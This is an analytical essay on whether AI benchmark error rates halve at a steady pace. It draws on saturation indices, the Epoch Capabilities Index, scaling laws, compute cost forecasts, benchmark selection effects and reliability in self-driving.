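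A benchmark can count as saturated without being solved. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far as the ceiling, because reliable human baselines and error floors are rarely available, so a benchmark on which five models all score 40% can count as saturated. They also deliberately understate test size in their index, replacing the number of problems with its square root to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating. On a test with 10,000 problems, scores ranging from 88% to 90% then give an index of 0.8, or high saturation. By ordinary sampling theory, that two-point gap is more than four standard errors, a clear difference. When the researchers used the true number of problems instead, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the five saturation classes.

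Larger tests were less saturated in the study, but this is partly built into the formula, because more problems mean a smaller standard error. The study also covers a single snapshot of each leaderboard, so it cannot show how fast any gap closed. Testing for a constant rate requires following the same benchmark over time.

### Three recent series

Three benchmarks from 2025 had low scores at first and have received a lot of attention since. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions written by experts in many academic fields. Each gap in the table is the distance to a perfect score.

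| Benchmark | Period | Gap | Halvings | Average halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | First 10 months | 95% to 52% | 0.9 | 11.5 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Next 4 months | 52% to 2.4% | 4.4 | 0.9 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 16 months | 97% to 5% | 4.3 | 3.7 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only questions | 20 months | – | About 1 | About 20 months |

On FrontierMath the halving time became almost thirteen times shorter, but the set of problems changed during that period. The benchmark started in July 2025 with 50 problems in Tier 4. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the earlier gap may therefore have come from faulty problems, and better models could not have closed that part.

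Even on the extreme assumption that 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were impossible to answer correctly, progress would have become three times as fast. The best system would have failed 91% of the remaining problems at launch and 17% ten months later, so the halving time would have fallen from 4.2 months in the first period to 1.4 months in the second. The errors probably had a smaller effect than this, because the 42% figure also covers easier levels of FrontierMath and an error in a problem does not always make it unsolvable.

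The last part of the series also depends on very few problems. With 43 problems, a gap of 2.4% is a single unsolved problem. If two had remained unsolved, the second period would have contained 3.5 halvings instead of 4.4. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which achieved this score in September 2026, later solved the remaining problem, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

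ARC-AGI-2 comes much closer to steady halving. Its gap was 97% in May 2025 and fell to 15.4%, then 7.5%, then 5% by September 2026, halving every three to five months. This is also evidence against a logistic curve, on which the odds of error would halve at a constant rate. The odds halve 7.5 times as the gap falls from 97% to 15.4%, but only 1.8 times as it falls from 15.4% to 5%, so the second stage should have taken about a quarter as long as the first. At three to five months per halving of the gap, the first stage took 8 to 11 months and the second took 5 to 8, far longer than a logistic curve would predict for the second stage.

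On FrontierMath, the logistic curve fits better than steady halving. The odds of error halved every 2.4 months in the first period and every 0.7 months in the second, a much smaller speedup than for the gap. If 42% of the original problems were impossible, these figures become 1.8 and 1.3 months, which is close to a constant rate. How well the logistic curve fits therefore depends mainly on how many of the original problems were faulty.

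The gap on Humanity's Last Exam has halved only once, in 20 months, which is too little data to test any curve or to show that the next halving will take as long. The FrontierMath gap took most of a year to shrink by nearly half and then almost vanished in four months. On a logistic curve, too, the first halving takes the longest.

Changes in how people run the tests add to the uncertainty in all three series. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's score often depends heavily on the wording of its instructions, the software around it and the computing power it is allowed to use for each problem. Using ten times as much computing power per puzzle, for example, can shrink the gap without a better model.

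### One capability number for each model

Because benchmarks saturate quickly, no single one covers a long period. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind therefore combined many benchmarks into one scale. They used the scores of models tested on both an old and a new benchmark to estimate how much harder the new one is. A model from 2023 can then be compared with one from 2025 even if nobody tested them on the same problems.

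Their statistical model gives each AI model one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point as capability changes. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small increase in capability takes models from failing most problems to solving most of them. A shallow slope usually means the problems range from easy to very hard, so scores rise slowly.

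The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing the scores. They did not use release dates or computing power in the fit, so any regularity over time comes from the scores and the shape of the equation.

A single number is a crude description of a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The predictions were still fairly good for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where they accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

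The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this model. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version uses the same equation but estimates a range of plausible values for each number. The index includes an AI model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%.

### From a rising index to falling errors

Steady growth of the index has a simple consequence for errors. If E is the error, or 1 minus the expected score, the equation above can be rearranged to give the odds of error:

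E / (1 − E) = e^(−α(C − D))

Suppose the capability of the best model grows by v points a year from a starting value C0, so that C = C0 + vt. Then

E / (1 − E) = e^(−α(C0 − D)) × e^(−αvt)

The first factor is constant, and the second falls by the same proportion every year. The odds of error therefore halve every

h = ln(2) / (αv)

years. Benchmark difficulty affects when the decline becomes visible, and the slope affects how fast it is. Each benchmark has its own constant halving time, so different rates on different benchmarks are compatible with a straight line for the index.

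Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has grown linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch gives slopes of 0.08 for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. The odds of error should then halve every 7.4 months on WeirdML and every 2.8 months on ARC-AGI. The next table shows the expected error for two benchmarks with these slopes, starting when the best model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

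| Time | Error at slope 0.08 | Error at slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year before | 75% | 95% |
| At 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year after | 25% | 5% |
| 2 years after | 10% | 0.3% |

Only the odds of an error halve at a constant rate. The error rate, shown in the middle column, falls at a pace of one halving every 20 months in the first year, every 12 months in the second and every 9 months in the third. This halving time approaches 7.4 months as errors become rare. The calculation uses a perfect score as the end point and doesn't include human performance.

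The same growth corresponds to METR's steadily doubling time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that their capability number accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. On their original scale, capability grew by 0.55 units a year, which means the horizon doubles about every four months.

### How steady the growth has been

The index has grown at a nearly constant rate since September 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. The index rose by 14.8 points a year over the first period and 14.9 over the second, slightly faster than Epoch AI's fitted trend of 14. The close match between the two rates is partly chance, because Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Across that range, the second rate would be between 11 and 19 points a year, so a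 moderate change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

The rate was not constant over a longer period. Epoch AI estimates growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. For a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, this would shorten the halving time of the odds from 13 months to 7. Someone who extrapolated the rate measured in 2023 would have expected progress at about half its later speed.

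The acceleration coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Ho and colleagues had also found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They cautioned that in simulations without any acceleration, their detection method still reported one 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI cites METR's time horizons, whose growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, as support. But the index and the time horizons are not fully independent. Both rely heavily on programming and other tasks that suit reasoning models, and many of the index's benchmarks for mathematics or long chains of reasoning date from 2024 or later. If the new benchmarks emphasise what the new models are best at, the index will rise faster even if the pace of progress on other tasks has not changed. Ho and colleagues thought their collection of benchmarks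 was probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning.

### How far the scale is a convention

The index has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The choice of these values doesn't affect the halving times. If GPT-5 were set at 170, the index would grow twice as fast, but every slope would be half as large.

The choice of the S-shaped equation matters more because it determines the spacing between models. Under this equation, an improvement from 50% to 73% equals one from 88% to 95% on the same benchmark, because both cut the odds of error by the same factor. No experiment has shown that these are equal steps in ability. A different equation could make the later step larger or smaller, and the same models would then lie on a curve instead of a straight line.

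Ho and colleagues tried such an alternative. They assumed that the score rises in a straight line with capability until it reaches 100%:

score = α(C − D), limited to values between 0 and 1

This version accounted for 86.8% of the variation in the scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped one. The two also did about equally well in cross-validation, where researchers test predictions on data they left out of the fit. But they have very different implications for the last stretch. If capability grows steadily in this version, the error falls in a straight line to zero, which is one of the rivals of steady halving.

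The fit could hardly have distinguished them, because it gives little weight to differences between small error rates. Ho and colleagues minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, and the typical difference was about 10 percentage points. If the equation predicts a 4% error rate and a model's is 1%, the 3-point difference barely affects the fit, although it amounts to two halvings. Epoch AI's current version treats scores near 100% as more precise, but at the noise level its starting assumptions treat as typical, a score with an expected error rate of 2% still has a standard deviation of about 3 points.

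The steady halving of the odds therefore largely restates the index in another form, and is not a separate finding about errors. To find out whether the last errors on a benchmark halve steadily, researchers need precise measurements near the top of that benchmark, like those ImageNet provided with its 100,000 test photographs.

The index is still useful evidence of the general course of progress. The ranking of models is much less sensitive to the equation than the distances between them are. The trend also doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly left out a random selection of benchmarks, the growth rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the trials.

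### Benchmarks that start hard and disappear when solved

All of these studies depend on which benchmarks people build and keep using. Designers prefer problems that current models fail, which exaggerates the gap at launch and makes the first improvement look faster than it is.

Suppose two equally capable models each solve half of 1,000 candidate problems, and their successes are unrelated. If a benchmark designer keeps only the 500 problems that the first model fails, the first model scores zero and the second solves 250, scoring 50%. The gap has halved without any progress in ability. Real models tend to fail on many of the same problems, so the effect is usually smaller, but selecting problems this way still shortens the time to the first halving.

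Researchers have the fewest results for the last few halvings of error, where the rival curves differ most. Once the best models score around 95%, developers have little reason to report the next result, and evaluators move on to harder tests. Epoch AI's collection of scores, from which Ho and colleagues took their data, prioritises benchmarks that are not yet saturated. Akhtar and colleagues excluded benchmarks without sufficiently current leaderboards.

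Ott and colleagues included a series of results only if it had at least five entries over at least a year, which excludes benchmarks that models solve within months as well as those on which nobody improves. About half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from fewer than three different dates. The clusters therefore describe benchmarks that were popular enough to attract repeated attempts and too hard to be solved within months.

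Selection also affects the estimated difficulty of new benchmarks. Almost all models score near zero on a new benchmark. The S-shaped curve is flat there, so a wide range of difficulties fits the data equally well. For this reason, Ho and colleagues thought their estimates for the newest benchmarks were probably too high. FrontierMath Tier 4 was among the hardest benchmarks in their December 2025 analysis, and less than a year later a model had solved almost all of it.

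Developers may also train their models for well-known benchmarks, which would close the gap faster on those tests than on the tasks they represent. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with others of similar age. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, equal to two to three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 19 benchmarks the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

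Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers refresh their problems regularly. Each refresh interrupts the series of scores, as the revision of FrontierMath did, unless evaluators also run new models on the old problems.

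## What could keep the rate steady and what could break it

The simplest explanation for steady halving is that a system's error tends to follow a power law in the computing power used to train it, and this computing power has grown exponentially for decades. If both trends continue, the error halves at a constant interval. This explanation also implies that a new method, a limit on spending or a mixture of easy and hard problems would change the rate.

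### From a power law to a halving time

With C for the number of operations that computers perform in training a system, the power law is

E = a × C^(−α)

where a and α are constants. If C grows by a factor of G each year, the error after t years is

E(t) = E0 × G^(−αt)

and the halving time is

h = 1 / (α × log2 G)

The first section took this same step for training data. Each halving multiplies the computing required by 2^(1/α), a factor that depends only on the exponent α. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) puts α between 0.05 and 0.15 for a wide selection of models. The table assumes that computing grows fivefold a year.

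| α | Computing needed for one halving | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 1,000,000 times as much | 8.6 years |
| 0.10 | About 1,000 times as much | 4.3 years |
| 0.15 | About 100 times as much | 2.9 years |

The growth rate of computing matters as much as the exponent. Douglas and Verstyuk cite an estimate that the computing used for milestone systems doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010 and every 6 months from 2010 to 2022. With α = 0.10, the faster growth would have shortened the halving time from 15 years to 5, even if systems had not become more efficient at using computing.

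Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the best-known measurements of such a power law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or word fragments. The models' loss, a measure of error, fell with an exponent of 0.05 over a hundred-million-fold range of computing, so each doubling of computing lowered the loss by about 3.4%.

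These curves may not simply mirror power laws in language, where a few words make up a large share of any text. In an experiment described in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), small neural networks learned to predict the next step of a random walk through a network of 8,000 points and 50,000 random links, which contains no power law. A power law still fit the loss much better than an exponential curve did. Its average squared error was about 7 times smaller when the researchers varied the size of the model and 24 times smaller when they varied the amount of data. Power laws in training may therefore be quite general, but the exponent varies between experiments. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the power law as a local description of the data.

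Steady halving can also arise without any growth in computing. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) describes how a person's skill approaches the level that a task requires. Over part of the range, skill grows at a rate proportional to the remaining distance, which is enough to make the distance halve steadily. If learning also slows over time, the distance follows a power law instead. A task far beyond the learner's skill produces no learning. A field of research might behave similarly if researchers can learn what to fix from the remaining mistakes, but the model describes individual people and is not evidence about research fields.

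### Better algorithms and error floors

Developers also learn to get more out of the same computing. OpenAI reported in 2020 that training a neural network to match AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, took 44 times less computing by May 2019 than it had in 2012. Translated used this figure in its resource hypothesis. Training efficiency thus doubled about every 15 months, which is equivalent to having 1.7 times as much computing each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in computing itself, this shortens the halving time at α = 0.10 from 4.3 to 3.2 years.

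Efficiency improved unevenly, both over time and across tasks. Across the record systems in OpenAI's list, it doubled every 13 months from 2012 to 2014, every 23 months from 2014 to 2017, and every 13 months from 2017 to 2019. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer, a new type of network, needed 61 times less computing than the method it surpassed, which was three years older. That is a doubling about every six months. OpenAI cautioned that it had only a few measurements on a few tasks. All of them also measure the computing needed to reach a level that some system had already reached, and the same improvements may help more or less when the goal is to set a record.

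An error floor changes the calculation in a different way. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the usual formula, with L for the loss and L∞ for its floor:

L = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

As with the floors in earlier sections, only the part of the loss above the floor halves at a steady rate. The floor also makes the exponent, α, look smaller than it is. If the floor makes up half of the current loss, the total at first falls as if α were half its true value, so an analyst who ignores the floor would measure 0.05 when the true exponent is 0.10. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening in their data, but expected the loss to level off before it reached zero.

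### Training loss and mistakes on tasks

The loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token of a text, averaged over the text. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 2.1, and halving this loss would raise the probability to about 0.35. Because this loss is not the share of wrong answers on a task, a forecast of task performance needs a second formula that links the two.

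Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, describe the link that holds in the best case, where x is the loss, y is the score on the task and a, b and c are constants:

y = a × e^(c × x) + b

When the error rate depends exponentially on the loss, a small drop in the loss can produce a large drop in mistakes. Suppose that the error rate on some task is proportional to e^(5x), where x is the loss, and that the loss starts at 2.0 and falls as a power law in computing with an exponent of 0.05. The error rate halves each time the loss drops by 0.14. The first halving takes 4.2 times as much computing, the second 4.7 times and the third 5.4 times. If computing grows fivefold a year, each of these halvings takes about a year, whereas the loss itself takes 8.6 years to halve. The factor of 5 in the exponent is invented, but the example shows that errors on a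 benchmark can halve much faster than the loss does. The halvings also become gradually slower, so a power law in the loss does not guarantee steady halving on the task.

Many tasks don't follow the formula. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, as the loss fell, performance got worse, rose and then dropped, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend. The pattern could also change with details of the experiment. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but improved regularly in another, which offered a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend seemed absent in one study only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.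 Some of the irregular curves might therefore look more regular with better experiments.

The link between loss and ability also depends on the training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that the choice of data has the most influence on how one loss translates into another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data have the same level of ability at a given loss, even if they differ in design or size. If developers train a new model on different data, it may therefore follow a different curve, and an exponent from the previous generation would no longer predict its errors.

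The derivation assumes a steady rate of growth, so its result cannot count as evidence that progress has been steady. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a polemic against predictions of superintelligence, El Louadi (2025) plots an "observed loss trajectory" that runs straight on a logarithmic scale from 2012 to 2025. He combined the growth of training computing with the power law from Kaplan and colleagues to get the line, so it had to be straight. He also interprets a decline in yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, as diminishing returns. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, as they would if the gap halved every 1.9 years.

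### A forecast of stagnation from 2020

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to estimate what further halvings would require. It covers 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and named-entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organisations in text). Where those papers gave enough detail, it compares the systems' error rates with the computing used.

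In theory, prediction error generally falls at best with the square root of the amount of data, as Makhoul and Schwartz found for queries about naval vessels, so halving it takes four times the data. Deep-learning models also need more parameters as their data grow, and the computing needed for training is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. Four times the data therefore takes at least 16 times the computing. At 16 times, α is 0.25, and if computing grows fivefold a year, the error would halve every 1.7 years.

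Actual systems did much worse. On ImageNet, computing grew with about the ninth power of performance, which Thompson and colleagues defined as 1 divided by the error. Halving the error therefore took 2^9, or about 500, times as much computing. Another estimate, based on hardware capacity and running time, gave the 14th power. For object detection, translation and named-entity recognition, the power was around 50.

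Thompson and colleagues then calculated the cost of reducing errors further. The best ImageNet systems of 2020 had an error rate of 11.5% with a single guess. Reaching 5% would take 100,000 times as much computing and cost about 100 billion dollars on the hardware of the time. They concluded that if trends continued, deep learning could not reach this or similar targets, and that researchers would have to find more efficient methods or see progress stagnate.

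Two years later, a revision based on 1,527 papers changed many of the numbers. Thompson and colleagues found that one halving on ImageNet took over 5,000 times as much computing, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,500 to 17,500. But the hardware-based estimate, which they used for the cost projections, had fallen from the 14th to the 11th power, and the best error rate had dropped to 9%. The projected cost of reaching 5% was now about a billion dollars, a hundredth of the earlier figure. For object detection, the projected cost of reducing the error to 30% fell far more, from a quadrillion dollars in 2020 to a million in 2022. The best error rate on that task had fallen from 46.7% to 38.7%, and the estimated power from around 50 to 16.

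Such large revisions show how unreliable these extrapolations are when few systems report how much computing they used. The 2022 estimate for object detection rests on 20 observations. For ImageNet, the two editions and two measures of computing give powers from 9 to 14, which means the error halves every 3.9 to 6.0 years if computing grows fivefold a year. The single-guess error fell from 11.5% to 9% between the two editions, a rate of one halving every 5.7 years, which is within this range.

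Thompson and colleagues found that a model in which the required computing grows exponentially with performance fit the data roughly as well as a power law, so the data could not establish that the power law was right. If computing grows exponentially over time, the exponential model makes the error fall like 1/t, so each halving takes twice as long as the last. With fivefold growth in computing, lowering the ImageNet error from 9% to 1% would take about 14 years under the power law and about a century under the exponential model.

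Experiments with a single type of model often suggest that each halving takes less computing, but Thompson and colleagues distrust them. Researchers often take a good model and measure how much worse smaller versions perform. If the small versions are unusually bad, extra computing seems to help a lot. For a type of image classifier called NASNet, this method gave an exponent of 5.3. At the amount of computing used by one of the largest image models, that rate predicted an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than any real system had achieved. This is a good reason to use estimates from record-setting systems instead when predicting future records.

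Those estimates already include some progress in algorithms, because later systems in the data use better methods as well as more computing. Thompson and colleagues separated the two in the revision and found that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing. Their revised estimate of the halving time, assuming fivefold growth in computing, is 4.5 years. Adding the gain from algorithms to the original estimate instead gives 3.6 years, but this counts part of the gain twice.

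The general stagnation that Thompson and colleagues warned of has not happened. The gap on FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, almost disappeared in little more than a year. This does not refute their forecast, which assumed that methods would not change. The 5% error target for ImageNet is also flawed, because about 12% of the validation labels are wrong and a system could reach 5% only by repeating many of those mistakes.

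### An index that doubles every three years

Douglas and Verstyuk studied AI research as a whole. They combined records for 8,858 task-dataset pairs from Papers With Code into an index of progress, which has doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. That doubling time is not equivalent to a halving time, because the index does not measure the gap to human-level performance.

When higher scores are better, the index counts each new record as a percentage gain over the previous one. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 75% counts as a 50% gain, one from 90% to 95% as 5.6%, and one from 98% to 99% as 1%, although all three halve the distance to a perfect score. For error rates and other measures where lower is better, a halving always counts as 50%. So the same improvement can count very differently depending on whether researchers report accuracy or error. The index also takes into account how many benchmarks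 are improving compared with how many were new in the past year, so it can keep doubling while old benchmarks saturate, as long as researchers make rapid progress on new ones.

To explain the growth, Douglas and Verstyuk use a production function, a formula economists use to relate output to capital and labour:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research, K the stock of computing power in the United States, L the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and A their productivity. The exponents come from national accounts, in which about 80% of the value that research companies add goes to their employees. By this formula, doubling the computing power raises output by 15%, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%.

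Doubling computing power every two years would by itself double output every ten years, which is how fast AI papers and patents have grown in the long run. The index has grown three to four times as fast. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI research has been taking a growing share of all computing. Their rough indicator is the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, which rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

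The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the index, but that comparison uses only 14 yearly values, and two steadily rising series will usually match well over so short a period. Adding researchers to the power law in computing is still useful. If the number of researchers grew by 5% a year and computing power doubled every two years, output would double every 6.4 years. If hiring stopped, doubling would take ten years. A steady rate may therefore require the workforce to grow along with computing, unless AI systems take over part of the research. Douglas and Verstyuk leave that effect for later work.

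### Easy errors disappear first

A benchmark can slow down even if computing and research continue to grow at the same rate. Suppose that half of a system's errors are easy to remove and halve every year, while the other half are hard and halve every five years. With t in years, the total is

E(t) = E0 × (0.5 × 2^(−t) + 0.5 × 2^(−t/5))

| Halving of the total | Time it takes | Total time so far |
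|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Second | 3.3 years | 5.4 years |
| Third | 4.7 years | 10.0 years |

After the second halving, only about 5% of the remaining errors are easy, so the total soon halves every five years, as the hard errors do. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first halving would expect the third after six years, but it takes ten. Nothing about the technology changed during this time, and each kind of error halved at a steady rate.

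With many levels of difficulty, the slowdown can continue indefinitely. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses a similar effect in language models that try each problem many times. On any single problem, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The paper proves that the average success rate across a benchmark improves more slowly, as a power law, if and only if enough of the problems have a very small chance of success on each attempt.

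The same mathematics applies to years instead of attempts. If the rates at which different errors shrink follow an exponential distribution, with many slow rates and few fast ones, the total error is

E(t) = E0 / (1 + t/c)

where 1/c is the average rate. With c = 3 years, this is exactly the power law in time from the first section's table of rival curves. Even a clear power law on a benchmark is therefore compatible with steady halving on every one of its problems.

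If each kind of error halves at its own steady rate, the total error can never start halving faster, because the fast-shrinking errors make up a smaller share of the total as time passes. A mixture of such errors therefore cannot explain the bursts of faster progress on some of the benchmark curves in the previous section.

### A finish line that recedes

The discussion so far has treated the end point as fixed. Steve Newman argues in *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 post on his blog Second Thoughts, that for broad goals, such as a machine that can do everything people can do, researchers may discover what the goal requires only as they approach it. Developers of self-driving cars could not learn how to handle debris on the road until their cars could stay in a lane, and the cars encountered emergency crews only after many more miles. Similarly, cancer researchers found drugs that killed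 cancer cells, then learned that a drug that helped one patient did not help another, and eventually concluded that cancer was many diseases.

A small calculation shows how this would affect a measured gap. Suppose engineers know of 100 problems with a product, and every three years they solve half of the problems on the list and discover 20 new ones. The list shrinks to 70 after three years, 55 after six and about 48 after nine, and eventually levels off at 40. In the first nine years the engineers solve more than 100 problems, but the gap stops halving even though they solve the same fraction of known problems as before.

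Newman concluded that time estimates based on current abilities tend to be too optimistic, but his own examples include tasks that required less than people expected. People once assumed that a computer would have to master thinking to play chess, and that a system would need substantial reasoning to do well on an advanced school biology exam. The requirements for a particular task can therefore turn out to be lower than expected, even if those for human-level intelligence as a whole turn out to be higher.

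A fixed benchmark avoids this problem because nobody can discover new requirements halfway through. On ImageNet's classification test after 2012, for example, the halving time had a clear meaning. But a fixed test measures less than the goal it stands for. In *AI is Racing Forward*, a later post on Second Thoughts, Newman argues that researchers test what is easy to test, such as passing the bar exam instead of practising law. Tasks with clear right answers and little background are also the easiest to train for, so progress on them exaggerates progress in general.

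One reader objected that several of Newman's counterexamples mainly reflect AI systems' lack of access to information. A system cannot reminisce with someone's old friend because it has never seen their messages and photographs, and it might find out why a team is underperforming if it could read the team's email. The objection is fair for these examples, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem, because nobody knows how large the gap on such tasks is until someone gives a system that access and scores the result. Benchmark designers therefore have to choose between measuring a narrow skill with a test that stays the same over time and measuring a broad skill with a test that changes. The claim of steady halving is much easier to test with the first approach.

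### How new methods change the curve

If a new method lowers the power law's constant a, the error drops once and then continues to halve at the old rate. With an exponent α of 0.10, a method equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing lowers the error by 21%, which puts progress about 1.4 years ahead of schedule when computing grows fivefold a year. The Transformer's 61-fold reduction in computing would lower the error by 34%. If a method raises the exponent, the rate itself changes. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 would shorten every later halving from 4.3 to 2.9 years.

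Other inventions let researchers use more computing. In the late 2000s, researchers began to train neural networks on graphics processors, chips designed for video games. According to Thompson and colleagues, this made training 5 to 15 times faster at first and over 35 times faster by 2012. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition that year, trained for five to six days on two of these chips. With α = 0.10, a 35-fold increase in computing would lower the error by 30%. The winning error rate fell by more than this in 2012 alone, so extra computing probably explains only part of the drop.

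A series can still look steady if many small improvements arrive at a regular pace, which is roughly how training efficiency on ImageNet developed. Larger inventions are harder to anticipate. Newman's example is o1, the OpenAI model that could sustain a long chain of reasoning. He says this ability came from a new training approach, not from greater scale. The power law in computing would not have predicted it, and the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in the same year. Newman expected that human-level AI would need more such inventions. If so, the long-run halving time depends on how often researchers make them, and a curve fitted between two inventions gives little information about that.

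### When the inputs stop growing

Exponential growth in computing comes mainly from cheaper hardware and higher spending. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing used by the largest systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, mostly because developers ran more machines for longer. When computing grows this way, costs rise almost as fast, so the growth cannot continue for long.

By a rough calculation, money could become a problem within a few halvings. If the computing used for training grows fivefold a year, the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, and better algorithms make computing 1.7 times as effective each year, then with α = 0.10 the error halves every 3.2 years and spending has to grow about 3.5-fold a year. For a developer that starts with a $100 million training run, the run that completes the first halving costs about $6 billion, the second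 over $300 billion, and the third about $19 trillion.

If spending stopped growing, hardware and algorithms would continue to improve, but the halving time would rise from 3.2 to 7.7 years. If algorithms also stopped improving, it would rise to 20 years.

Directing more of the world's computing to AI can delay the slowdown only briefly because, as Douglas and Verstyuk point out, AI's share can't exceed 100%. If the share were 18% today, it could grow at most 5.6-fold. At α = 0.10, that growth would produce a quarter of one halving.

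Training data have to grow too. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best use of a thousandfold increase in computing was to train a much larger model on about 6.5 times as much data. Under a later formula that Douglas and Verstyuk describe, model size and data should grow at the same rate, so the same increase in computing requires about 32 times as much data. Developers following the later formula would therefore run out of suitable text sooner. Kaplan and colleagues also give a formula for the combined effect of model size and data, in which enlarging the model eventually helps little if the data stay fixed. If limited model size and limited data contribute equally to the loss at the start, even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only 6%.

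How soon these limits would stop the halving on a particular benchmark depends on how much more computing each halving takes. If each halving multiplies the computing needed by a thousand, budgets allow two or three more. If the factor is about five, as in the example with the exponential link between loss and mistakes, the same budgets allow many more, and models may stop making errors on the test before they reach these limits.

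## Reliability in driving and long tasks

A car that completes only 95% of its trips safely still needs a driver, so its developers have to keep cutting the failure rate well past the point where most benchmarks fall out of use. Driving therefore gives some evidence about the last few halvings. Long computer tasks pose a similar problem, because one mistake among hundreds of steps can spoil the result.

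### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described progress there as a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work".

Each nine, such as the step from 99% to 99.9% reliability, amounts to about 3.3 halvings of the failure rate. With F for the failure rate, F0 for its starting value, W for the work done so far and w for the work that one nine takes, Karpathy's rule is:

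F = F0 × 10^(−W/w) = F0 × 2^(−3.32 × W/w)

Halving the failure rate thus takes about 30% of the work needed to add a nine of reliability. The failure rate halves steadily with effort, but it halves steadily over time only if the team does the same amount of work every year. If the team doubles its yearly work, each halving takes half as long.

The rule is far more optimistic than the power law in the previous section, where each halving multiplies the computing needed. With an exponent of 0.10, each additional nine would take ten billion times as much computing as the system had already used. Both can hold only if effort means something different in each, for example if "work" in the rule means years of a team's time and the team's computing power grows exponentially during those years.

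Karpathy's own figures are rough. He recalled "maybe three nines or two nines" of progress in about five years at Tesla. The failure rate would have halved every nine months if it was two nines and every six months if it was three, and the final failure rate would differ tenfold. He also did not say whether the nines referred to trips, miles or difficult situations.

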